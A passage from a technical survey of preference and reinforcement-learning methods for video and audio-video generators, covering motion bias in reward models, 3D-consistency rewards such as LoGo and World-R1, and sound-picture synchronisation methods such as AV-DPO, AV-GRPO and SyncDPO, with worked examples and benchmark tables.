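DenseDPO trained on GPT o3's labels scored 0.842 for prompt alignment, 0.368 for visual quality, 0.598 for temporal consistency and 0.672 for dynamic degree. These scores are close to those with human labels, but the GPT o3 version used all 55,000 pairs, 5.5 times as many as the human-labelled version. GPT o3 detected distorted faces and limbs but misinterpreted complex actions such as cartwheels, partly because one second is too short to show them.

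Adding labels improved visual quality, but label accuracy mattered more. Doubling the human labels raised visual quality from 0.376 to 0.395, while halving them lowered it to 0.305 and reversing 40% of them lowered it to 0.250. Half-second segments gave results similar to one-second segments but needed twice as much labelling, and two-second segments gave worse results.

### Weighting pairs by their motion

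DenseDPO needs a suitable real video for every prompt. Yang and colleagues instead use ordinary preference pairs and reweight the winner's and loser's terms in the DPO loss. Their reward model estimates object and camera movement in each clip. The winner's error difference is weighted by 0.5 + σ(m) and the loser's by 1.5 − σ(m), where m is the winner's total estimated movement minus the loser's.

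If the winner moves more, with m = 2, the weights are 1.38 for the winner and 0.62 for the loser, so training imitates the livelier winner more strongly. If the winner moves less, with m = −2, the weights are swapped. Training then imitates the more static winner less strongly, as intended, but it also pushes the model harder away from the livelier loser.

With these weights, VideoCrafter2's dynamic degree was 43.3, slightly above the original model's 42.5. VideoDPO's was 32.6, but it also used a different reward model to choose the pairs, so the weights may not account for the whole difference.

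### Separate scores for motion and picture quality

Reward models can have the same bias. Wu and colleagues made frozen versions of 10,000 generated videos by repeating a single frame from each. VisionReward scored the frozen version higher about 70% of the time, while VideoAlign, the reward model from Liu and colleagues, did so about 20% of the time. VisionReward learns how much each quality should count from people's overall choices, whereas VideoAlign averages its scores for visual quality, motion quality and prompt alignment. Wu and colleagues concluded that it is better to collect and predict separate scores.

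According to Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), training on HPSv3, a score for picture quality and prompt alignment, made its video generator's output more static, and adding a motion reward counteracted this. However, *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) reports that generators still find shortcuts under combined rewards. It proposes adjusting the balance between rewards during training and giving less weight to scores that have levelled off.

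A separate motion score helps only if it falls when motion disappears. In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested this with edited videos from VE-Bench, a benchmark for video editing, and the three altered copies described above. VideoAlign's motion-quality score was highest for one of the altered copies in 98% of cases. Picking one of the four versions at random would select an altered copy 75% of the time. The overall VideoAlign score, at 76%, was therefore no better than chance, and the motion score was much worse. The average motion score rose from −0.65 for the originals to −0.13 for the frozen copies. Only the prompt-alignment score was usually highest for the original.

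Part of the reason may be that VideoAlign's motion score does not take the prompt into account, so a video in which nothing moves gets the same motion score whether or not the prompt asked for a somersault. Wu and colleagues' more favourable result probably reflects the prompt-alignment score, since they selected prompts that call for movement.

People judged the altered copies very differently. In a study with 25 raters, 96% of votes favoured the original over the copy with every second frame repeated. This is compatible with annotators choosing stiller clips in ordinary preference data if they choose them for having fewer faults, since the altered copies have no fewer faults than the original. But repeating frames also makes movement jerky, so the votes may partly reflect a dislike of that.

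Li and colleagues then tuned a video editor, UniVideo, on a combination of scores for instruction following, source preservation and temporal consistency. Motion fell by 61%, while a measure of prompt alignment improved. Tuning CogVideoX-2b on the same combination increased motion by 19%, though that test used only eight source videos. A reward that scores altered copies higher is a warning sign, but this does not reliably predict what training will do.

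### Cleaner labels

Another possibility is that the bias comes from asking people to compare clips at all. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators pass or fail each video on its own for physical plausibility, deformed subjects and fit with the prompt. Five annotators agreed 77% of the time when labelling single videos and 55% when comparing pairs. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for pairs, where 1 is perfect.

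SoliReward builds pairs by matching any video that passed with any that failed, even if their prompts differ. It also pairs videos that both passed and treats them as ties. For a score difference d, the loss on a tie is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.127 when they differ by 2. It discourages the reward model from giving a few acceptable videos extremely high scores, which a generator could exploit.

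The method made training more effective. Lian and colleagues trained the generator HunyuanVideo with group-relative reinforcement learning, using their reward model to score plausibility and deformity. The generator's VBench2 score for realistic human figures rose from 0.843 to 0.900, compared with 0.870 when the reward was VideoAlign's motion quality score. When SoliReward was trained without the ties, the generator scored only 0.869, although that version of SoliReward was almost as accurate a judge.

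None of this shows that cleaner labels preserve motion. An almost still video of an intact person can pass on both plausibility and deformity. Treating all passing videos as equal should stop the reward model from scoring the still ones above the others. But pairing videos across prompts could teach it to score calm scenes higher if, for example, videos of gymnasts fail more often than videos of landscapes. In Lian and colleagues' tests, their method also raised VideoAlign's motion quality score from −0.10 to 0.33. Since frozen copies scored higher than moving originals in Li and colleagues' test, that rise could come from fewer deformities, less motion or both.

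### Teaching reward models to notice lost motion

A more direct approach is to include clips with weakened motion in the reward model's training data. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) creates slow-motion versions of videos by dropping frames and interpolating new ones, then pairs them with normal videos whose individual frames are equally good, so the ranking model can tell them apart only by their movement. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, let the reward model select its criteria for each prompt, so it can add one for action and physics for scenes with vigorous movement.

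Li and colleagues found that their own reward model needed an explicit motion input as well as new training pairs. Without that input, when the model compared an original video with a copy that repeated every second frame, it chose the original only 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. They therefore added the differences between neighbouring frames as an input. With this input and training on pairs of original and altered videos, the model chose the original every time, and 91% to 100% of the time for three kinds of alteration that were absent from training.

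A model trained only on such pairs might simply reward more movement. To prevent this, the researchers added clips with each frame randomly shifted and rotated. The reward model scored real movement above the random jitter only 53% of the time without these examples, and every time with them. A further term kept its scores close to those of the original reward model, and removing that term lowered their correlation with human quality ratings from 0.57 to 0.40.

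When Li and colleagues tuned the two generators on this reward, motion rose by 1% in UniVideo and by 9% in CogVideoX-2b. Tuning CogVideoX-2b on VideoScore, another learned video reward, had cut its motion by 42%.

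## Keeping a scene consistent as the camera moves

A video generator has to redraw every object as the camera moves, even when the scene itself is still. Some generators take a camera path along with a starting picture or a text prompt, and produce what the camera would see on that path. Their developers hope to let people explore the generated places and let robots train in them.

*Logo* (Ma, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes three common faults: an object changes its appearance, something appears or vanishes, or an artifact such as a floating blob covers part of the picture. The whole layout can also shift. In one example, the numbers on a wall become distorted and the wall turns to face another way. Long videos are especially difficult because small errors in single frames can accumulate over time, as Li and colleagues note in their survey.

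Consistency under camera movement follows strict geometric rules, so software can check whether a set of frames could all show the same static scene. Developers can therefore build preference pairs and rewards without human judges, although the resulting scores are still proxies.

### One geometric score for each video

In *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025) used a rule that relates two views of a static scene. A point in one frame, such as the corner of a window, lies somewhere along a straight line of sight from the camera. Seen from a second camera position, that line of sight appears in the picture as a line, called the epipolar line, and the corner must lie on it. The epipolar error measures how far matching points are from their epipolar lines. Software finds distinctive points that appear in both frames, estimates the camera geometry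 that fits most of them, and averages the error over all the points and several pairs of frames.

Their method, Epipolar-DPO, uses this average to choose the winning and losing videos. The researchers generated three videos per prompt with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, then trained the model with Flow-DPO. The epipolar error fell from 0.190 to 0.131. Annotators judged 71.8% of the trained model's videos geometrically consistent, compared with 54.1% before training.

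A video that repeats a single frame is perfectly consistent, so this reward also favours stillness. The researchers removed nearly still videos from the training data and added a term that rewards variation between frames. Dynamic degree fell from 0.751 to 0.627 without the term, but only to 0.710 with it. Making the term's weight 100 times larger raised dynamic degree to 0.860 but lost the improvement in consistency, with an epipolar error of 0.192.

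The choice of point-matching software created other shortcuts. Training with SEA-RAFT favoured oversaturated scenes. LightGlue found its matches in the clean areas of faulty videos, so those videos had misleadingly low errors. Kupyn and colleagues chose SIFT, a much older method.

*VideoGPA* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking pairs of frames is too local, because a video with frozen regions or collapsed textures can still pass. Its method uses VGGT, a neural network that estimates depth and camera positions from a set of frames. It uses these estimates to combine the pixels of ten frames into one 3D cloud of coloured points, then projects the cloud back into each frame. If the scene is consistent across the frames, the projections match the originals. The video's score is the average mismatch, or reprojection error.

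Du and colleagues trained CogVideoX with DPO on about 2,500 pairs chosen this way. In a study where 25 participants picked the best of four videos, VideoGPA won 53.5% of the votes and Epipolar-DPO won 22.4%. However, Kupyn and colleagues got similar results when they compared the two kinds of score on their own model. The epipolar error was 0.105 with the reprojection score and 0.098 with their own score, which this measure favours.

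Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *World-R1*, used reinforcement learning with Flow-GRPO. Their reward also starts from a 3D reconstruction of each video, and adds up four scores:

- how closely the reconstruction resembles the video when rendered along the same path
- how closely the camera followed the requested path
- how sound the reconstruction looks from a new viewpoint, according to a vision-language model
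- picture quality, according to HPSv3

The vision-language model is instructed to give low marks for a static camera. This discourages nearly still videos, but it also penalises videos whose prompts ask for a fixed camera.

In a study with 25 participants, people chose World-R1's videos over those of the original Wan2.1 models for geometric consistency in 92% of comparisons. Wang and colleagues also found that their own reward could be hacked. After every 100 steps, they added a phase of training on about 500 prompts that call for vigorous movement, with picture quality as the only reward. When they left these phases out, the reconstructions matched the videos slightly better, with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) rising from 27.63 to 27.89 decibels (a gain of 10 decibels would mean one tenth of the squared error). But the average VBench quality score fell from 85.21 to 82.64, which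 they attribute to rigid or nearly still clips.

### Why an average hides a local fault

Epipolar-DPO, VideoGPA and World-R1 each give a whole video a single score. Ma and colleagues show a video in which a door changes between frames, but the video still scores highly because the rest of the scene is consistent.

Suppose a video has an error of 1 everywhere except at a broken door, which covers 1% of locations and has an error of 10. The mean error is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, only 9% higher than without the fault. Another video with no broken objects might have an error of 1.1 everywhere, perhaps because its textures are slightly less stable. Its mean is 1.10, so a preference pair based on the mean would have the video with the broken door as the winner.

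The problem gets worse as videos get longer. A fault that covers a tenth of the picture for 8 frames takes up 1% of an 80-frame video but only 0.2% of a 400-frame one, where it raises the mean by 1.8%.

Even a score that ranked the videos correctly would not show where the fault was, so the problem of credit assignment would remain. DenseDPO's labels for each second narrow down when a fault occurs, but not where it is in the frame.

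### Dividing the scene into cells

Ma and colleagues' method, LoGo, published in October 2026, scores different parts of the 3D scene separately. Like VideoGPA, it uses a version of VGGT to turn selected frames into a single point cloud. It then divides the space into cubic cells, called voxels, with sides a tenth of the scene's depth. Depth is measured at the 90th percentile so that a few very distant points do not distort it. A 240-frame video typically has about 3,000 occupied voxels, each with about 200 points.

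Every pixel belongs to the cell that contains its point. The method projects the cloud back into the pixel's frame and compares the projected colour and depth with the pixel's own. The error of cell i is the average over the set of pixels S_i that belong to it:

e_i = (1/|S_i|) · Σ [ α · ‖projected colour − pixel colour‖² + (1 − α) · |projected depth − pixel depth| ]

The number α sets the balance between colour and depth, and was 0.5 for two of the three generators tested. If a bookshelf appears halfway through a video, the early frames show a bare wall where later ones show books. A single point cloud cannot match both, so the error is high in the cells around the bookshelf and stays low elsewhere.

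A cell is also a better unit than a fixed patch of the frame. Reinforcement learning compares several videos made for the same camera path, but the generator follows the path slightly differently each time. The same patch of the same frame may show the door in one video and the wall beside it in another, whereas a cell covers roughly the same part of the scene in both.

### Videos that turn blurry and grey

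Training on the cells' errors alone made the videos more consistent, but also blurrier and greyer. Ma and colleagues consider this reward hacking, because smoother edges lower the depth error and duller colours lower the colour error.

Making frames greyer can greatly reduce the measured error between them. Suppose the same spot on a wall has a brightness of 0.8 in one frame and 0.6 in another, on a scale where mid-grey is 0.5. The squared difference is 0.04. Moving both values halfway towards grey gives 0.65 and 0.55, with a squared difference of 0.01. The error falls by three quarters, which raises PSNR by 6 dB, although the two frames differ just as much relative to the remaining contrast.

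Blur lowers the colour error in a similar way. If a sharp edge between black and white is one pixel out of place, one pixel is wrong by 1, and the squared error is 1. If the edge is spread evenly over four pixels, the same shift makes four pixels wrong by 0.25 each, for a total squared error of 0.25.

LoGo has two defences against this. One is to blend each cell's score with a global score, based on the average error over the whole video. With e for the global error, the reward for cell i is

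r_i = ½ + ¼ · clip( (ē_i − e_i)/Z_i ) + ¼ · clip( (ē − e)/Z )

A bar marks the average over the videos in the group, Z is a scaling factor, and clip limits the value inside it to between −1 and 1. The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1, and a part that is average in both respects gets ½.

Suppose a video is better than its group overall, with a global term of 0.5, which is within the clipping range, but its door is much worse than average, with a local term of −1. The door's reward is 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. A defect-free part of the same video with a local term of 0.4 gets 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.725. A global reward on the same scale would give every part 0.75, including the door.

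The main experiments used DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that moves the generator towards content with a reward above ½ and away from content with a reward below ½. The generator works on small blocks of compressed video, so each block gets the average reward of the cells visible in it. In the example, training moves the generator away from the broken door and towards the rest of the video. But the blend limits how strongly training can move the generator away from a fault. If the video had the highest possible global term, the door's reward would be exactly ½, and training would not move the generator towards or away from it.

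The other defence is to alternate between rewards. Training cycles through steps that use the consistency reward, steps that use HPSv3 for picture quality, and steps that use a reward for following the camera path. World-R1 alternates in a similar way, but its main phase adds rewards for picture quality and camera path to the consistency reward.

The table shows the effect of each defence on Lingbot2, one of the three generators. PSNR here measures how well each frame matches a projection of the other frames, in colour and depth. The rotation error is the difference between the requested and actual camera movement. The last column is VideoAlign's visual quality score.

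| | PSNR (dB) | Rotation error | HPSv3 | VideoAlign quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.0 | 13.2° | 5.09 | 0.21 |
| Local reward only | 18.2 | 11.2° | 4.47 | 0.32 |
| Local reward, with alternation | 18.3 | 8.9° | 4.94 | 0.38 |
| Full LoGo | 18.2 | 8.9° | 5.18 | 0.37 |

The local reward alone produced all of the full method's gain in PSNR, but the HPSv3 score fell from 5.09 to 4.47. VideoAlign's score rose from 0.21 to 0.32, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that picture quality had improved.

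Alternating between rewards recovered most of the loss in HPSv3, which is unsurprising because HPSv3 was one of them. The further rise from 4.94 to 5.18 is more informative because it came from adding the global consistency score. Ma and colleagues found that the global score is harder to hack in this way than the local one, but it isn't clear why, since greyness and blur lower the global error too.

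Consistency rewards do not always blur the picture. Du and colleagues found that sharpness rose after VideoGPA training, from 300 to 839 for the model that starts from an image. VideoGPA's error includes a perceptual comparison as well as squared colour differences, which may reduce the reward for blurring. The sharpness measure also responds to noise, so a higher value may not mean a better picture. In their main test of the same model, PSNR fell from 22.85 to 21.24, perhaps because sharper details leave larger differences when they don't line up.

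### Three generators and two benchmarks

Ma and colleagues tested LoGo on three generators with 14 billion parameters each. Lingbot2 generates 12 frames at a time and continues from what it has already made. Lyra2 generates 80 frames at a time and keeps a 3D record of earlier views. UniWorld generates a single clip of 80 frames. The researchers trained all three on 1,700 scenes from DL3DV, a collection of real places filmed with a moving camera. Assigning pixels to cells took 9 seconds of a 1,920-second training step on 64 processors, so the local reward adds almost nothing to the training time.

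Existing tests of 3D consistency mostly used short videos with a single camera movement, so the researchers built their own, TrajectoryBench. It has 2,000 tasks, each with a starting picture and a camera path. The easy paths have one movement over 80 frames. The hard ones have seven or eight movements over up to 240 frames, and may go far from the starting view or return to the same place from a different angle. Some paths pass through a door into a space that the generator has to invent. The other benchmark uses 100 DL3DV scenes kept out of training, with their original camera paths.

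These are the results for Lingbot2 on TrajectoryBench.

| | PSNR (dB) | Epipolar error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.0 | 1.507 | 13.2° |
| VideoGPA | 16.1 | 1.486 | 13.1° |
| World-R1 | 16.0 | 1.515 | 13.1° |
| Global reward only | 17.1 | 1.306 | 11.2° |
| LoGo | 18.2 | 1.111 | 8.9° |

LoGo's 2.2 dB gain corresponds to about 40% less squared error. Half of that gain came from the global reward alone, which gives each video one score, as VideoGPA does.

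The comparison with VideoGPA and World-R1 is not a clean test of local rewards, because Ma and colleagues adapted both methods, which were designed for short videos from models without camera control. World-R1 raised PSNR by 10 dB in Wang and colleagues' own tests on the smaller Wan2.1 model, but made no difference in Ma and colleagues' tests. Differences in the generators and measures could explain much of the discrepancy, but settings that did not suit the new models could also have contributed. LoGo's own global-only version is a fairer comparison.

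If averages hide local faults, LoGo's advantage over that version should grow as paths get longer and more complicated, and it did. Its lead in PSNR was 0.8 dB on easy paths, 0.9 dB on medium ones and 1.3 dB on hard ones. On the DL3DV scenes, PSNR was 13.1 dB for the base model, 13.8 dB with the global reward and 15.8 dB with LoGo, so the local reward accounted for most of the gain there. In a separate test of video length, LoGo reduced Lingbot2's epipolar error by 24% at 80 frames and 62% at 400 frames.

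The researchers also tried other ways of localising the reward. On hard paths, scoring each window of 40 frames separately gave a PSNR of 16.3, scoring each frame gave 16.4, and scoring each patch of the picture gave 16.2. All three beat the global reward (15.7) but fell short of scoring cells in 3D space (17.2).

Cell size also affected the rotation error, which was 14.5° with cells five times as wide, worse than the base model's 13.2°. Ma and colleagues suggest that penalising a large area can train the generator to turn the camera less, so that less of the area is visible. With small cells, turning less would also hide parts that score well. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because an even larger cell width gave an error of 10.3°.

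The other two generators improved less. PSNR on TrajectoryBench rose from 16.8 to 18.0 for UniWorld and from 17.7 to 19.0 for Lyra2, and the global reward alone produced more than half of each gain. Some measures did not improve. UniWorld's rotation error rose from 13.8° to 14.0°, and its epipolar error on medium paths stayed at 0.760. Lyra2's error in camera position was 0.100 before training and 0.101 after. Only Lingbot2 clearly improved at following the camera path on TrajectoryBench.

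Ma and colleagues report that LoGo also beat the global reward when they trained UniWorld with two other algorithms, Flow-GRPO and DRaFT. DRaFT calculates how small changes in the generator's weights would change the reward and adjusts the weights directly.

### How independent the measurements are

The training reward and the main test of consistency both reconstruct the scene from the video, project it back into the frames and compare colours and depths. To reduce this overlap, Ma and colleagues used the network Depth Anything 3 instead of VGGT to compute the PSNR figures above. They also left each frame out of the point cloud used to test it, so that it could not match itself.

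Changing the network may not make the test much more independent. Du and colleagues ranked more than 3,000 groups of videos by reprojection error, and Depth Anything 3 gave the same order as VGGT in every group. They take this as a sign that the score is reliable, but it also means that Depth Anything 3 is unlikely to reveal a fault that VGGT misses. The ranking from an older network, DUSt3R, matched VGGT's on only 80.8% of pairs. LoGo's camera errors are also measured with VGGT.

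Epipolar error is better evidence, because it needs neither network and does not compare colours directly. LoGo lowered it by 26% for Lingbot2. But epipolar error doesn't detect loss of picture quality. Using the local reward alone made the videos blurry and grey, yet gave an epipolar error of 1.078, slightly better than the full method's 1.111.

Picture quality is harder to establish, because HPSv3 was a training reward and VideoAlign's score rose even for the blurred videos. Ma and colleagues report only automatic measurements. Wang and colleagues did test a reconstruction-based consistency score against human judgement, and people agreed with its ranking in about 91% of comparisons. That supports using such scores on ordinary videos, but the agreement may not hold for videos from a generator trained to raise a similar score.

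LoGo also assumes that the scene is static. A person walking through a room would make frames inconsistent even in a realistic video, so using this reward on scenes with movement could bring back the bias towards stillness. Training only on static scenes may still help with other scenes. Kupyn and colleagues trained this way, and VideoAlign rated their model's videos above the original model's about 58% of the time on three benchmarks that weren't limited to static scenes. Videos longer than 400 frames remain difficult, and Ma and colleagues think these may need generators with a better memory of what they have already shown, which a reward cannot supply.

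## Sound and picture generated together

Developers who want generated sound to fit the picture rely mostly on learned scores. Software can check frames against the rules of geometry when a camera moves through a static room, but no such rules fix how a footstep or a slammed door should sound. When sound and picture don't match, developers also have to work out which is at fault. If a bark comes half a second after the dog's mouth opens, the bark may be late or the mouth early, and a single score for the clip does not show which.

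### How a joint generator links the two streams

A joint generator turns noise into a video and its soundtrack in one denoising process. At each step, the prediction for either stream depends on the current state of both, so sound and picture can adjust to each other.

*JavisDiT++* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a joint generator from Wan2.1, a silent video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The network divides the video and the soundtrack into small pieces and processes them as one sequence. Its attention layers let every piece draw on every other piece in either stream. The layers in between use separate weights for sound and picture, so learning to produce sound does less damage to the model's existing ability to generate video. Each piece of sound also gets the same time index as the frames it accompanies, which reduced the measured timing error by 14% without slowing generation.

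Other generators use a separate network, usually called a tower, for each stream. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter generator whose towers run independently for the first half of their layers and exchange information in the second half. A learned gate, with values between 0 and 1, scales how much each tower takes in from the other.

### Scoring timing and meaning

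The usual measure of timing is DeSync, the average size in seconds of the offset between sound and picture, ignoring which one is ahead. Lower scores are better. Synchformer, a network that takes in both streams, estimates each offset by picking one of 21 possible values.

AV-IB measures how closely a soundtrack and its video match in meaning. It uses ImageBind, a network that gives related sounds, pictures and texts similar embeddings (lists of numbers). The score is the cosine similarity between the soundtrack's embedding and the video's, and higher is better.

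A clip can do well on AV-IB and badly on DeSync, or the reverse. A late bark should hardly change AV-IB, because the clip still contains a bark and a dog. A meow timed exactly to a dog's mouth movements could get a good DeSync score. A third measure, JavisScore, applies ImageBind to short stretches of a clip, so both kinds of fault affect the score.

### Winners with better pictures and worse sound

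In February 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced AV-DPO, a version of Flow-DPO for video with sound. For each of 30,000 prompts, they took three clips from the generator and one real recording. Automatic scorers rated every clip on its audio, its video and the match between them. The audio and video ratings covered quality and fit with the prompt, and the match rating combined ImageBind similarity with Synchformer's offset.

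Let V be the trained network's velocity error on a clip's video minus the reference network's, and let A be the same difference for the audio. With w for the winner and l for the loser, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( −β_v · (V_w − V_l) − β_a · (A_w − A_l) )

The constants β_v and β_a set the weights of the video and audio streams. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 3,000 worked best for video and 1,000 for audio, but they report their final settings as 1,000 for video and 3,000 for audio.

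The loss allows only one winner per pair, which is a problem if the winner has the worse soundtrack. Suppose one clip scores 0.9 for video, 0.3 for audio and 0.6 for the match between them, while another scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. The first clip wins on average score, by 0.60 to 0.57. The table compares two possible networks, using invented errors and β = 10 for both streams.

| | V_w − V_l | A_w − A_l | Margin | Loss |
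|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the winner's picture and the winner's sound | −0.05 | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Favours the better picture and the better sound | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.693 |

The second network has learned what it should about each stream, but its loss is no lower than before training. The loss therefore trains the audio part to imitate the worse soundtrack.

DenseDPO handled a similar problem across time by labelling each second separately. The equivalent here would be to reverse the sign of the audio term whenever the loser sounds better. Liu and colleagues instead keep only pairs in which the winner is better on audio, on video and on the match between them. If the three ratings were independent, one clip would lead on all three in only a quarter of comparisons. The team still obtained about 25,000 pairs, helped by the real recordings, which make up about 70% of the winners.

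### What the stricter rule changed

Liu and colleagues compared the ranking rules on 1,000 test prompts. FVD measures how much the generated videos, as a group, differ from real ones, and FAD does the same for audio, so lower scores are better on both.

| | FVD | FAD | AV-IB | DeSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 221.3 | 5.51 | 0.194 | 0.807 |
| Winner has the best average | 199.7 | 5.28 | 0.199 | 0.810 |
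| Winner leads on all three | 198.5 | 5.32 | 0.201 | 0.776 |
| Winner leads on all three, no real recordings | 234.7 | 5.43 | 0.197 | 0.833 |

The two rules improved video quality by almost the same amount. FAD was slightly better with the averaged score, so the audio results do not show the harm that the worked example predicts. Perhaps the errors cancel, because an average also selects winners with better sound and worse pictures.

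The clearest difference is in timing. DeSync hardly changed with the averaged score but fell by 4% with the stricter rule. Using ranks instead of scores gave a similar contrast, 0.810 against 0.773. Averaging can produce a winner whose sound and picture fit together less well, and the stricter rule excludes such pairs. But the effect is small, and Synchformer was used both to help choose the training pairs and to measure the result.

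The real recordings mattered more than the ranking rule. Without them, both FVD and DeSync were worse than before preference training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the generator's own clips for a prompt often differ too little to guide it. AV-DPO may therefore work largely by imitating real clips, especially as its loss also includes the ordinary flow-matching term. Training on the winners alone would have helped separate the effect of imitation from that of learning preferences, but their comparison does not include it.

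People noticed the improvement more than the automatic scores would suggest. In blind comparisons on 100 prompts, three volunteers per prompt chose clips from the model with AV-DPO over 25% more often than clips from the model without it. This supports the method as a whole, but the volunteers did not compare the two ranking rules.

### Holding one stream fixed

Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. Group-relative methods reinforce samples that score above their group's average, but a joint generator's samples differ in both sound and picture. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed AV-GRPO, which varies only one of the two at a time.

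The table uses invented scores for three clips to show why this helps. It leaves out the synchronisation score and the usual division by the standard deviation. In the last two columns, all three videos share one soundtrack, which scores 0.4.

| | Video score | Own audio score | Total | Advantage | Total with shared audio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
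| Clip 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | +0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Clip 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

When both streams vary, the best video gets no reinforcement because its soundtrack is poor. Training reinforces the second video, which is below average, because it happened to come with good sound. With a shared soundtrack, the audio score is the same for every clip and cancels out when training subtracts the average, so the advantages rank the videos correctly.

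AV-GRPO first generates one clip and keeps its audio, including every partly denoised state. It then generates a group of eight videos from different noise, denoising each alongside those same audio states. The video and audio towers exchange information at every denoising step, so if the method fixed only the finished soundtrack, the videos would still develop alongside different intermediate sounds. Training then updates the video tower and leaves the audio tower frozen. After four training steps the roles switch, and the audio tower trains on the same 32 prompts alongside fixed videos.

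This also makes the comparison of timing fairer, because every sample in an AV-GRPO group is paired with the same audio or video. In an ordinary group, a sample may get a good synchronisation score only because it was paired with something easy to match, such as a steady scene.

Improving one stream at a time could miss changes that require both to move together. Xu and colleagues prove that alternating between streams reaches the best joint solution, but only if each phase solves its problem exactly and the streams do not depend on each other too strongly. For example, suppose there are two sounds and two pictures, and each sound should appear with its own picture 90% of the time. Changing either stream then shifts the probabilities in the other by 0.8. Multiplying the two shifts gives 0.64, so at most 64% of the remaining error is left after each round. If the streams should match 99% of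 the time, that limit rises to 96%, and progress could be very slow. The guarantee is therefore weakest when sound and picture are well matched, which is the goal of training. The proof also assumes that the finished generator alternates between streams, whereas joint generators such as LTX-2.3 denoise both in parallel.

### AV-GRPO on LTX-2.3

Xu and colleagues tested AV-GRPO on LTX-2.3, an open generator with 22 billion parameters. They mainly compared it with GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before adding them up, so that a score with a wide range cannot dominate the total. AV-GRPO combines its rewards in the same way, but the GDPO run sampled sound and picture together and updated both towers at every step.

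The table gives results on JavisBench, a set of about 10,000 prompts. CLIP measures how well the picture fits the prompt, and CLAP does the same for the sound. "Small update" means training changed only a small set of added weights.

| | Visual quality | Audio quality | CLIP | CLAP | AV-IB | DeSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3 | 5.855 | 5.097 | 0.318 | 0.408 | 0.212 | 0.757 |
| GDPO | 5.870 | 5.406 | 0.313 | 0.431 | 0.224 | 0.708 |
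| AV-GRPO, small update | 5.816 | 5.633 | 0.330 | 0.449 | 0.236 | 0.554 |
| AV-GRPO, full training | 5.902 | 5.798 | 0.327 | 0.468 | 0.247 | 0.607 |

AV-GRPO improved synchronisation much more than GDPO did, but with the small update, visual quality was below the base model's. With full training, the visual realism score on a second benchmark, VABench, fell from 4.399 to 4.395. Compared with the small update, full training gave a worse DeSync on JavisBench but a better one on VABench (0.542 against 0.594).

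GDPO used the small update's settings, so the fairest comparison is between 0.708 and 0.554. The gap is large, especially since GDPO updated both towers at every step and AV-GRPO updated only one. However, Xu and colleagues tuned those settings for AV-GRPO, and both methods used DeSync as a training reward. The rise in AV-IB is more independent evidence, because ImageBind was not a reward, and it suggests that sound and picture also came to match better in meaning. The researchers report no human comparison.

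Separating the streams did not prevent reward hacking. The audio tower raised its audio quality and synchronisation scores by drifting away from the sounds specified in the prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore added a rule that if a group's average CLAP score falls below a threshold, only CLAP counts until the average recovers. The video tower's output became overexposed after a few iterations, which they corrected by reweighting the denoising steps. The towers also needed different amounts of random noise during sampling, 0.02 for video and 0.8 for audio, and separate phases make such settings easy to apply.

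Freezing one tower also saves memory, which allowed the researchers to train all 22 billion parameters on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

### Mistimed copies of real recordings

A developer can also target timing by choosing the losers carefully. *SyncDPO* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) uses real, synchronised recordings as winners and damaged copies of them as losers. This requires no human labels, no reward model and, for most kinds of damage, no generated clips.

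They tried five kinds of damage, each applied to either the sound or the picture:

- speeding it up or slowing it down, by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5
- replacing it with the sound or picture from another recording
- shifting it by up to 2.5 seconds
- blanking out 10% to 30% of it
- replacing it with the generator's own version

Changing the speed and replacing a stream worked best across speech and other sounds. Blanking was harmful. On AVSync15, a set of clips of animals, instruments and other sound sources, it worsened FVD from 388 to 1,748 and also worsened the timing. Training against a loser that is clearly wrong can therefore still make the generator worse.

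SyncDPO combines the two best kinds of altered soundtrack, replaced and slowed, and gradually makes the task harder. Replaced soundtracks are easier to recognise because their content is usually wrong as well as their timing, while slowed ones have only the timing wrong. Training starts with equal numbers of each, and the share of replacements falls by one percentage point every 100 steps.

These pairs are more informative than two independent clips because one stream is identical in the winner and the loser. When the picture is the shared stream, the network's errors on it can differ only because of the accompanying sound, so that part of the loss directly reflects how sound and picture match. The errors on the altered stream may give the network an easier cue. For example, a slowed recording can sound unnatural in itself, and a generator could learn to avoid that without learning anything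 about timing.

Cheng and colleagues tested SyncDPO on Ovi, a two-tower generator. The table shows DeSync on three benchmarks after training on 10,000 clips from a general video collection. The last column gives FVD on GreatestHits, a set of videos of people hitting and scratching objects. "Ordinary DPO" used the best and worst of three generated clips, ranked by DeSync.

| | AVSync15 | GreatestHits | VABench | FVD (GreatestHits) |
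|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovi | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 352.7 |
| Imitation of real clips | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 322.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 349.5 |
| SyncDPO | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 383.3 |

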